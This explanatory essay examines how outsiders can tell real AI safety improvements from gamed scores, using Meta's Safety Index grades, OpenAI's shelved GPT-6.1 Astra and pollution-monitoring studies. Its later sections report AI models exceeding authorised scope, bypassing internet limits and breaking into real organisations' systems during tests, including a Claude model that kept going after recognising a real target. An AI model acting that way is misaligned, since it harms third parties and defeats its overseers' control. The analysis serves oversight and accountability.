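Few people who rely on a safety score will read an auditor's full report, so most have to work from public evidence. The cases so far suggest six questions to ask when a company's score rises.

1. Did the score move with the rater's rules, and faster than practice could change?
2. Did anything change that the company does not control?
3. Did documents improve while outcomes did not?
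4. Do the results sit just past a bar?
5. Did practices that nobody scores get worse?
6. Did a rule ever stop or delay something profitable?

An honest company can look bad on any of these questions, and a company that games its score can look good on several, so the answers are only evidence about whether an improvement is real. Some answers are much stronger evidence than others.

### What a cheap sign is worth

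Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Let R mean that a company's practice really improved, C that it made only a cosmetic change, and S that outsiders see a certain sign, such as a new policy. Then

P(R | S) = P(R)·P(S | R) / [P(R)·P(S | R) + P(C)·P(S | C)].

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 companies whose scores rise have really improved and the other 70 have made cosmetic changes. Publishing a policy is easy, so 90% of the companies that improved and 80% of the others might do it. Seeing a published policy should then raise the probability of real improvement only from 30% to 33%. Delaying a launch after a bad test is expensive. If 60% of the companies that improved and 10% of the others do it, seeing a delay raises the probability from 30% to 72%.

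| Out of 100 companies | Really improved | Cosmetic change | Share that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a policy | 27 | 56 | 33% |
| Published no policy | 3 | 14 | 18% |
| Delayed a launch | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| Delayed no launch | 12 | 63 | 16% |

The strength of a sign depends on the ratio of the two percentages, which is 1.125 for the policy and 6 for the delayed launch. It would take about fifteen independent signs as weak as the policy to equal one delayed launch. Such signs are rarely independent, because a company that publishes one policy for show will probably publish others.

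A sign that is easy to produce can still be informative when it is missing. In the table, companies without a policy are almost as unlikely to have improved as companies that never delayed a launch. An outsider can therefore reasonably count the lack of a safety framework against Mistral or DeepSeek, without giving much credit to the five companies in the AI Safety Index that have one.

### What each question can show

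When a company's score jumps in the same month that the rater changes its rules, as scores at Sustainalytics did, a change in the company's practices probably did not cause the jump. A company can publish a policy within weeks, but it needs months to recruit biologists and run a new set of tests. The company may still be innocent if it was disclosing old work, or if the rater added a criterion because the whole industry was already changing. To find out, an outsider needs dated versions of the rules and the scores on each item before and after the change. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index choose their own weights, so outsiders have to compare companies instead. New rules or new graders should move many scores at once, while an improvement at one company should move only that company's score.

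Outside records, such as payroll data, court files and benchmark runs by a university, can show whether the work itself changed. They help only if they begin before the score rose and cover the same practice, and records on AI companies often don't. In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute used results from a contest in which people attacked AI agents, and from a security test by Cisco. By 2026 it had replaced both with a collection of six benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, and the companies had replaced their models. To measure a trend, someone would need to run the same test on both the old and the new models. An outside record is also less independent than it looks if the company paid for it.

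**Documents and outcomes.** If a company's documents improve for years while its accident record does not, the documents probably have little influence on the work. The comparison is weak over shorter periods because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a company has one serious incident every two years on average, and new safeguards halve the rate. The chance of a year without an incident rises from 61% to 78%. Such a year is only 1.3 times as likely at a company that improved as at one that did not, so it is almost as weak a sign of improvement as the published policy. Some outcomes also become known only years later, as when a court rules on old conduct. The comparison therefore needs a long record that gives the dates of both the conduct and the report.

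**Results near a limit.** Results that gather just on the passing side of a limit suggest that someone aimed at it, whether by stopping work there, repeating a test until it passed or writing down a false figure. But honest companies also aim at limits, and a rule-maker may have set the limit where most results already lay. Three results near a limit will all pass by chance one time in eight if each is equally likely to fall on either side, so the three Grok results just under xAI's honesty limit prove little. The Gujarat researchers had a much stronger case because they had many readings and independent rechecks. To check a benchmark for this pattern, an outsider needs every result, including the attempts that the company did not publish.

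**Unscored practices.** A company may raise its score by taking effort away from work that nobody grades, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. But unscored work can also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as new weaknesses in a new kind of AI model. Data are scarce because unscored practices usually leave no public record. The best substitute for that record is a second rater with a different scope, or a new edition of the same scorecard that grades something earlier editions left out.

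The US Justice Department asks whether compliance concerns have ever stopped a deal, and outsiders can ask whether a safety rule has ever stopped or delayed a launch. If it has, that is strong evidence that the rule constrains the company, because following it cost money, unless the company had other reasons to wait or did not much want the product. If not, the rule may be empty, but it may also be that no dangerous model has come along yet, or that engineers fix problems early because they know the rule would stop them. An outsider needs to know the planned launch date, the test result, the rule's wording at the time and roughly what the delay cost.

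### Meta's rise from 1.06 to 1.32

Meta's total in the AI Safety Index rose from 1.06 (D) in Summer 2025 to 1.32 (D+) in Summer 2026. For each domain, the Future of Life Institute published a number in 2025 but only a letter grade in 2026. The ranges in the table again assume that the Institute rounds scores down.

| Domain | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D (1.00) | D+ (1.3 to 1.7) | +0.3 to +0.7 |
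| Current Harms | D+ (1.65) | D- (0.7 to 1.0) | −0.95 to −0.65 |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ (1.50) | C- (1.7 to 2.0) | +0.2 to +0.5 |
| Existential Safety | F (0.33) | F (0 to 0.7) | −0.33 to +0.37 |
| Governance and Accountability | D- (0.85) | D+ (1.3 to 1.7) | +0.45 to +0.85 |
| Information Sharing | D (1.00) | D+ (1.3 to 1.7) | +0.3 to +0.7 |

Without Current Harms, Meta's average would have risen by almost half a point, from 0.94 to about 1.4. The new total is only 0.02 above the cut-off for a D+, but that is almost certainly chance, since Meta cannot control an average of several reviewers' confidential grades that finely.

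Meta's gain of 0.26 over the full year was not unusual. Google DeepMind gained 0.25, and Z.ai gained 0.26 without publishing a safety framework. Three of the seven reviewers in 2026 had not graded the Summer 2025 edition, so some of these gains may come from the change in reviewers. But 0.22 of Meta's 0.26 came after Winter 2025, while the other seven companies graded in both the Winter 2025 and 2026 editions lost points. A more generous panel could explain that difference only if it was more generous to Meta alone.

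The evidence that practice improved is weakest in Governance and Accountability, probably the domain with the largest gain. In Summer 2025 this domain included lobbying on AI safety laws. Reviewers marked down Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for opposing such laws, and credited Anthropic and xAI's chief executive for supporting some of them. By 2026 the Institute had moved lobbying to Information Sharing. Over the year the governance grades of Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose and those of Anthropic and xAI fell, as one would expect from the move alone. But the move had probably happened by Winter 2025, when Meta's total was up by only 0.04, so it cannot explain most of the overall gain. Meta also answered the Institute's survey in 2026, unlike in Summer 2025, and its answers gave reviewers whistleblowing rules to credit.

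The evidence of real improvement is strongest in Risk Assessment. The model card for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's flagship model in Summer 2025, mentioned tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks but gave no numbers and hardly any detail, and it reported nothing on automated AI research or deception. For Muse Spark, its 2026 flagship, Meta published tests in all these areas and compared the results with those of other models. It named eight outside organisations that helped, including Apollo Research and the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also reported that without safeguards the model met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which a company concerned only with its image might have withheld.

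Some of this may reflect incomplete disclosure, since Meta may have tested Llama 4 more than it said. The outside organisations could contradict a false account, but Meta does not specify its financial ties with them or whether they may publish their findings. Meta summarised Apollo's findings itself, and it mentions no independent review of its own tests.

Meta's framework also grew. Zhu traced 49 commitments in version 1.1 and found 81 material changes in version 2, from 2026. Of these changes, 57 added a commitment, 13 made one stricter, and 11 weakened, removed or relocated one. The number of commitments roughly doubled, which could reflect better practice or padding. Reviewers praised the threat modelling but objected that Meta does not disclose its thresholds, gives its board no power over releases and has retreated on pausing.

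At least 23 of the 34 changes that Meta's own account left out must have added to or strengthened the framework, because only 11 changes went the other way. A company that had enlarged its framework for show would probably have advertised those additions. This counts only slightly in Meta's favour, since graders read the framework itself. Meta also reports that it added safeguards to Muse Spark until it judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower". The framework may therefore have affected a product, although Meta set the threshold, ran the tests and judged whether the safeguards were enough.

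Meta's Information Sharing score rose, although the company still publishes neither its system prompts nor a specification of how its models should behave. Answering the survey counts toward this score too. Reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle. In 2025 it had lost points because its leaders played down extreme risks.

Current Harms is the domain meant to cover outcomes, but the evidence behind its fall is too thin to show that Meta's documents improved while its conduct got worse. Four of the nine indicators are benchmarks, and the Future of Life Institute had no result for Muse Spark on any of them. That left five indicators, including two new ones on serious incidents and military use.

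The incidents evidence available to reviewers included a New Mexico jury's finding that Meta was liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children, with penalties of $375 million. Court filings alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had personally approved minors' access to romantic chatbots despite warnings from his staff. Meta replied that the state had picked its documents selectively. Some of this conduct probably predates the 2025 grade, so the fall in the grade may reflect a new question and new evidence about old behaviour.

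Meta therefore seems to have tested its 2026 flagship more thoroughly than its 2025 one, and it certainly told outsiders more. It also promises more in its framework, but there is little evidence of how far the framework governs what its staff do. Part of the governance gain probably came from the reorganised index and from Meta's survey answers. The record doesn't show whether Meta's models became safer, and it contains no evidence that Meta made any of these changes to raise its grade.

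### GPT-6.1 Astra

Safety tests seem to have recently stopped a profitable launch at OpenAI. The company had planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release in September after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

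OpenAI had other reasons to wait. A model that oversteps its authority is a bad product, and business customers who let it act on their systems would be harmed first. The release might have been delayed anyway. After an incident on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

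A public accident would also have been unusually damaging so soon after the attack on Hugging Face and just before the White House accord. OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at the time, according to Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

These motives make a delayed launch weaker evidence of real improvement. The illustrative example assumes that only 10% of companies with cosmetic changes would delay a launch. If 40% of them would do so under this much pressure, a delayed launch would raise the probability of real improvement to 39% instead of 72%.

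It is also unclear whether a rule stopped the launch. Managers can cancel a release that their company's framework would allow, and OpenAI's framework lets its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group. In February, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had resolved a doubt about the same framework in its own favour and released GPT-5.3-Codex. The September decision may therefore reflect the circumstances more than the rule. OpenAI may also have lost only some time by stopping the launch, because Gray Swan's tracker has since covered a GPT-6.2 Astra.

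Still, holding back a model that fails its tests is an actual safety practice, whatever the motive, so the decision was not gaming. The motive matters for predicting whether OpenAI would do the same when it faced less public attention. Outsiders could judge that better if the company published the provision it applied, if any, and the dates of the test result and the decision.

### Dismissing real improvement

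Someone who has learned how companies game indicators can easily wrongly treat every rise as cosmetic. In the illustrative table, a sceptic who gives credit only for delayed launches overlooks 12 of the 30 companies that really improved. If outsiders often make this mistake, a company gains no more from real work than from a new document, so it has less reason to do the work.

A company that hires biologists only to get a better grade is not gaming, because it has still hired the biologists. People often mistake this kind of improvement for gaming because they suspect the company's motives.

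Candour can also make a company look worse than its silent competitors. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after staff across the company were already using the model. The 2026 report cites this as a weakness. The same table lists the timing for Anthropic and Google DeepMind as "not specified", and neither company receives that criticism. If readers penalise the one company that answered, the others have a reason to stay silent.

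Some safety work leaves none of the signs that outsiders look for. China requires AI services offered to the public to pass a government-supervised security assessment, and regulators may run their own tests, as the Future of Life Institute noted in 2025. A Chinese company may therefore have done work that its model card does not mention, so a missing document is weaker evidence of missing work at a Chinese company than at an American one. An F for Risk Assessment can still be right, because that domain mainly covers catastrophic risks, and China has no binding national rule on those.

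The evidence needed depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A legislator who thinks crediting a cosmetic change is five times as bad as dismissing a real improvement should credit an improvement only if the probability that it is real is above 5/6, or about 83%. A single delayed launch, which puts that probability at 72%, would therefore not justify repealing an audit requirement. A journalist who considers the two mistakes equally bad could still report that the company had probably improved.

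## Which indicators resist gaming

Outsiders would make fewer mistakes in both directions if they relied on indicators that a company cannot cheaply raise without doing the work. A small model shows how much the cost of gaming matters. Suppose a company can raise its score through real effort r, such as running better tests, or cosmetic effort g, such as polishing documents. Graders cannot tell the two apart, so the score is r + g. The efforts cost the company c_r·r²/2 and c_g·g²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. If a point of score is worth v to the company, it picks r and g to maximise

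v(r + g) − c_r·r²/2 − c_g·g²/2.

It adds each kind of effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, at r = v/c_r and g = v/c_g. The cosmetic share of the gain is therefore

g/(r + g) = c_r/(c_r + c_g).

If c_r is 4 and c_g is 1, 80% of the gain is cosmetic. If checks raise c_g to 16, the cosmetic share falls to 20%.

The share of real effort in the score does not depend on v. If investors start to care more about the score, the company increases real and cosmetic effort in the same proportion, so a rise in its score is no more trustworthy than before. Checks also make the company look worse. With v = 8, they lower the score from 10 (2 real and 8 cosmetic) to 2.5, although real effort is still 2. Nursing homes' staffing figures fell in a similar way when payroll records replaced the homes' own reports.

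In this model, checks remove gaming without adding any real work, because effort spent on one doesn't make the other harder. If the same engineers did both, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, making gaming harder would also free some of their time for real work.

### How much weight a gameable indicator deserves

A rater who cannot make gaming more expensive can make it less rewarding by giving the indicator less weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much less. Their examples are search rankings and credit scores, but the model fits AI companies too. Each company has a natural level n of the indicator, which is what the rater wants to know, and a gaming ability a. The rater sees only

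x = n + m·w·a,

where w is the weight on the indicator and m is how easy the indicator is to manipulate. With a higher weight, companies game more, so x depends more on gaming ability and less on what the rater wants to know.

In Frankel and Kartik's worked example, natural levels and gaming abilities vary equally and are unrelated, and m is 1. A naive rater sets the weight at 1, because x matches n perfectly in data from before anyone had a reason to game. Once companies start gaming, a rater who keeps adjusting the weight to fit new data settles at about 0.68, where the weight in use is also the one that best fits the data. They show that the best weight is lower still, at about 0.59. Companies then game so little that a weight of about 0.74 would fit the data better, but the rater has to stay at 0.59, because companies that expected 0.74 would game more.

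If the rater gives the indicator a weight of 1, the rater's average squared error is as large as if the rater had ignored the indicator, even after correcting for the average amount of gaming. The error falls to 32% of that level at a weight of 0.68 and to 29% at 0.59. Most of the benefit in this example therefore comes from lowering the weight to 0.68 to allow for gaming. Lowering it further can help much more under other assumptions, for instance if the best companies are the worst at gaming.

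When a rater has several indicators, Frankel and Kartik suggest cutting the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. A scorecard would then give a published policy less weight than its past association with good practice would justify. The rater must be free to keep to these lower weights. A bank that deliberately underused credit data would lose out to its competitors, and ESG raters competing for investors may be in the same position. Non-profit scorecards have more freedom. The recommendation also assumes that everything a company does to raise an indicator is gaming, and it could reverse if the rater also wants to encourage real work.

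Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule can encourage real work. In their classroom example, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to a student's test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. If only the test counts, the student gains most by cheating. If the test and the homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the average and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student studies. When marks rise in proportion to effort, any weight on the test between one third and two thirds has this effect.

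The student studies because matching an hour of study would take 80 minutes, 40 of cheating and 40 of copying. If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would match an hour of study, and no rule that rewards higher marks could make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any such rule can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

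Raters of AI companies should look for sets of indicators that all improve when a company makes its model safer, but that the company would have to fake one by one. If engineers fix a model's tendency to help with cyberattacks, its results should improve on the company's own tests, a university's benchmark and a public attack contest. Training the model on the benchmark's questions would improve only its benchmark score.

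### Six properties

The theory and the earlier cases point to six properties that make an indicator hard to game.

1. Faking the indicator costs about as much as doing the work.
2. The company neither chooses nor pays the checker.
3. The company does not know when a check will come.
4. Outsiders fix the definitions.
5. Outcomes count, as well as documents and procedures.
6. Several raters with different methods score the same practice.

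No single property is enough to make an indicator resist gaming. Volkswagen's cars passed an official test that measured an outcome because they could detect when they were being tested. xAI reported that a Grok model lied on fewer than 1% of questions after the company had narrowed the definition of a lie. The Gujarat experiment changed several of these properties at once, so it can't separate their effects. Studies of air pollution give more direct evidence on predictable checks and on who controls the instruments.

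### Air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency uses readings from local monitoring sites to decide whether a county's air is clean enough. Many sites measure fine dust and soot only one day in six, on dates the agency publishes a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements, which do not depend on whether a monitor is running, to compare pollution around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013.

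The satellite detected 1.6% less pollution on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekends and weekdays. The gap was more than 7% where a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost zero where the air had recently been good. There was no such gap around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared when a monitor that measured every sixth day was shut down. The monitoring schedule therefore probably caused the gap.

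Local governments may have helped reduce pollution on monitored days. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less, on those days. Zou's evidence suggests that polluters cut back on monitored days rather than shifting pollution to other days. The improvement was real but brief, like the increase in nursing home staff during inspections.

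The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a larger gap, with fine-particle pollution about 9% higher on unmonitored days at sites that measured every third day. Of the sites where the air was worse on unmonitored days, 18% would have failed the federal standard if those days had counted. The Inspector General stressed that the analysis did not show malicious behaviour at any specific site. The EPA agreed to share the schedule only with the state, local and tribal agencies that run the monitors and with their laboratories, and to screen sites against other pollution data. Restricting the schedule hides it from factories but not from local governments, which also suffer when a county fails the standard.

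Whoever runs a monitor can switch it off. The Inspector General found that pollution was about 4% higher when sites that were supposed to measure daily were offline. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a method to detect whether local governments skip monitoring when they expect bad air.

The EPA's Acid Rain Program is a trading scheme for power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions. If a plant's data fall below a required level of completeness, the regulator fills the gap with the highest recent reading, according to an interview with Zou in Resources. Plants therefore gain nothing by losing data, and very little data is missing.

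China's central government suspected local officials of tampering with air quality data and took the monitoring out of their control. It introduced automatic monitors that, according to *E vs G*, a study of the policy's side effects on company accounts, send readings in real time to the central government and the public. *Can technology solve the principal-agent problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the figures for 654 stations just before and after the day of the switch. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. The air cannot have become so much dirtier at all these stations on the day they were automated, so the old figures must have been too low. Part of the jump may have occurred because the new instruments measured differently. People also searched online for face masks more often after the change, which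 suggests that they had relied on the old figures.

Automation did not end the problem, because someone has to maintain the monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, studies the firms that China assigns to run stations in particular cities. The assignments were unrelated to a city's economy or environment, and no firm worked in its home city. But some cities then signed other contracts with the firm that ran their monitors, and pollution readings dropped around the time of signing. The reform had no effect on such contracts where officials were 58 or older, who had less reason to want good figures because they were too old for promotion. A government could similarly assign an auditor to an AI company and still get a lenient report if the company hired the same auditor for other work.

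### Incident reports as indicators

Incident reports are among the few AI safety indicators that record outcomes, because they describe what went wrong in practice. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies revealed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Outsiders could not have learned this from the companies' safety frameworks or scorecard grades.

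OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reconstructs the events from an OpenAI presentation. By his account, OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

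OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, told its testing partner and the organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. The earliest case dated from April. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

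Anthropic published some embarrassing details. In all four runs that hit one company, the model identified the target as real but never stopped for that reason. Another model uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic also listed ways its incidents were less worrying than OpenAI's, notably that its models used an internet connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's broke out through an unknown flaw. Both facts seem correct, but Anthropic had an interest in making the comparison.

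Meta's incident became public through the press, when Mann reported in The Information (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*) that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed that company's internal systems. Meta then confirmed the breach, according to Fortune (2026). Huo (2026, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*) described Meta's statement as very brief and vague. Willison (2026) later covered Google's confirmation in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

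### What goes wrong when outsiders count incidents

At the end of August, a table of known breaches would have listed three organisations broken into by Anthropic's models and none by Google's, although Google's models had also broken into three by then. Willison joked that Gemini had finally caught up on "Felony Bench", an imaginary benchmark of such crimes. A real benchmark of this kind would be seriously flawed because a company can keep its count low by not looking for breaches.

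Suppose Company A's models cause four breaches, and A searches its records and publishes all four. Company B's models cause ten, but B never searches, and the victims notice only one. The count is four for A and one for B, so the more dangerous company looks four times as safe. Arlen and Kraakman described the same problem in corporate crime. Punishing disclosure would also leave everyone knowing less, because Anthropic might never have searched its records if OpenAI had kept quiet.

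Companies that disclosed safety failures have already faced bad publicity and political criticism. OpenAI admitted in its technical report that it had missed warning signs, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with that admission. Two days after Meta confirmed its breach, a letter to the company, published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and urged federal testing standards and a legal duty to disclose such incidents. A duty to disclose would reduce the disadvantage candid companies face compared with silent ones, but it would not reveal breaches that a company never looks for.

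Incident databases add errors of their own. The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, which uses AI-generated summaries, has two entries that appear to describe the same Meta breach. According to *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), the model altered another company's systems and harmed its property. According to *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), it did no damage. Meanwhile, a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers all three of Anthropic's breaches. Counting these entries would give two incidents at Meta and one at Anthropic.

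A contractor's mistake can also raise several companies' totals at once. The security company Irregular was involved in the tests behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google breaches. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Anthropic and Meta cases to configuration errors. Two breaches that share a cause are weaker evidence about the companies than two independent ones, although each company was responsible for checking its contractor's work.

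Raters can use incident reports better by scoring how a company handled an incident instead of how many it had.

- How many test runs did the company search? Anthropic's figures work out at one breach in 23,501 runs. A count without the number of runs cannot be compared with anything.
- Who found the incident? A company that finds a breach nobody else had noticed has shown that its monitoring works, even if late.
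- How long did it take to tell the victims and the public?
- Can anyone outside the company confirm the account? Hugging Face published its own technical report on the OpenAI attack, according to Fortune (2026), so OpenAI was not the only source.

A company can also influence outside confirmation. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to analyse the attack, and they published 91 pages of analysis. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The warning signs OpenAI had missed came weeks before the breach, so outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of that period. That account was unflattering, which is some evidence that OpenAI was not hiding much.

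Raters could also borrow the Acid Rain Program's rule for missing data. If a company did not publish how many runs it had searched, raters would give it the worst result among the companies that did. Companies would then gain by searching unless their results were worse than the rest.

### Rating the AI indicators

The table rates eight AI safety indicators on the six properties. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence on each indicator, and another reader might rate several indicators differently.

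| Indicator | Costly to fake | Independent checker | Unannounced checks | Outside definitions | Outcomes count | Several raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Company's own benchmark result | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Outside benchmark on a released model | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Scorecard grade | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
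| Safety headcount or compute share | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Audit by a firm the company picks | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Voluntary incident report | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Launch delayed after a bad test | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

Incident reports get a "No" for cost because a company can fake a clean record by staying silent, though it has no reason to invent a breach. Their checker is partly independent because victims and journalists sometimes discover incidents that companies don't report. Published frameworks get only a "Partly" for several raters because the two main raters, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, share evidence.

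Adding up the answers would be misleading, because a delayed launch has only one of the six properties but is still strong evidence. An outside benchmark does best overall, but it covers only the model. Checking the company's practices requires someone inside it, and AI companies do not yet face unannounced inspections.

### What resistance costs

Better checks cost more. Zou cites EPA estimates from 1993 that a pollution monitor costs about $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 to run one day in six. With about 600 sites on the six-day schedule, the agency saved about $12 million a year, but polluters could anticipate the readings.

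Raters could make gaming harder by keeping secret how they weight each indicator, but this would be unfair to some companies. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can work out a hidden rule by watching the decisions it produces, and that secrecy favours insiders. A large AI company might hire a former grader or know the reviewers personally, while a small developer would have to guess the weighting. A company with a low grade would also struggle to find out why or to show that the rater had made a mistake.

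Raters can avoid much of this unfairness by publishing the criteria and keeping only the timing or the sample secret. A company would then know that an inspector may ask for the test records behind any launch, but not when or for which launch. It could prepare only by keeping good records for every launch.

Outcomes are hard to fake, but the ones that matter most are too rare to score. Suppose one company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a safer one has a 0.5% chance. A year without a catastrophe is only 1.005 times as likely at the safer company. In the earlier illustration, a delayed launch was six times as likely at a company that had really improved. Equally strong evidence would take about 356 years without a catastrophe. Raters therefore have to score near misses, such as a breach during a test, and they depend largely on the companies to report them.
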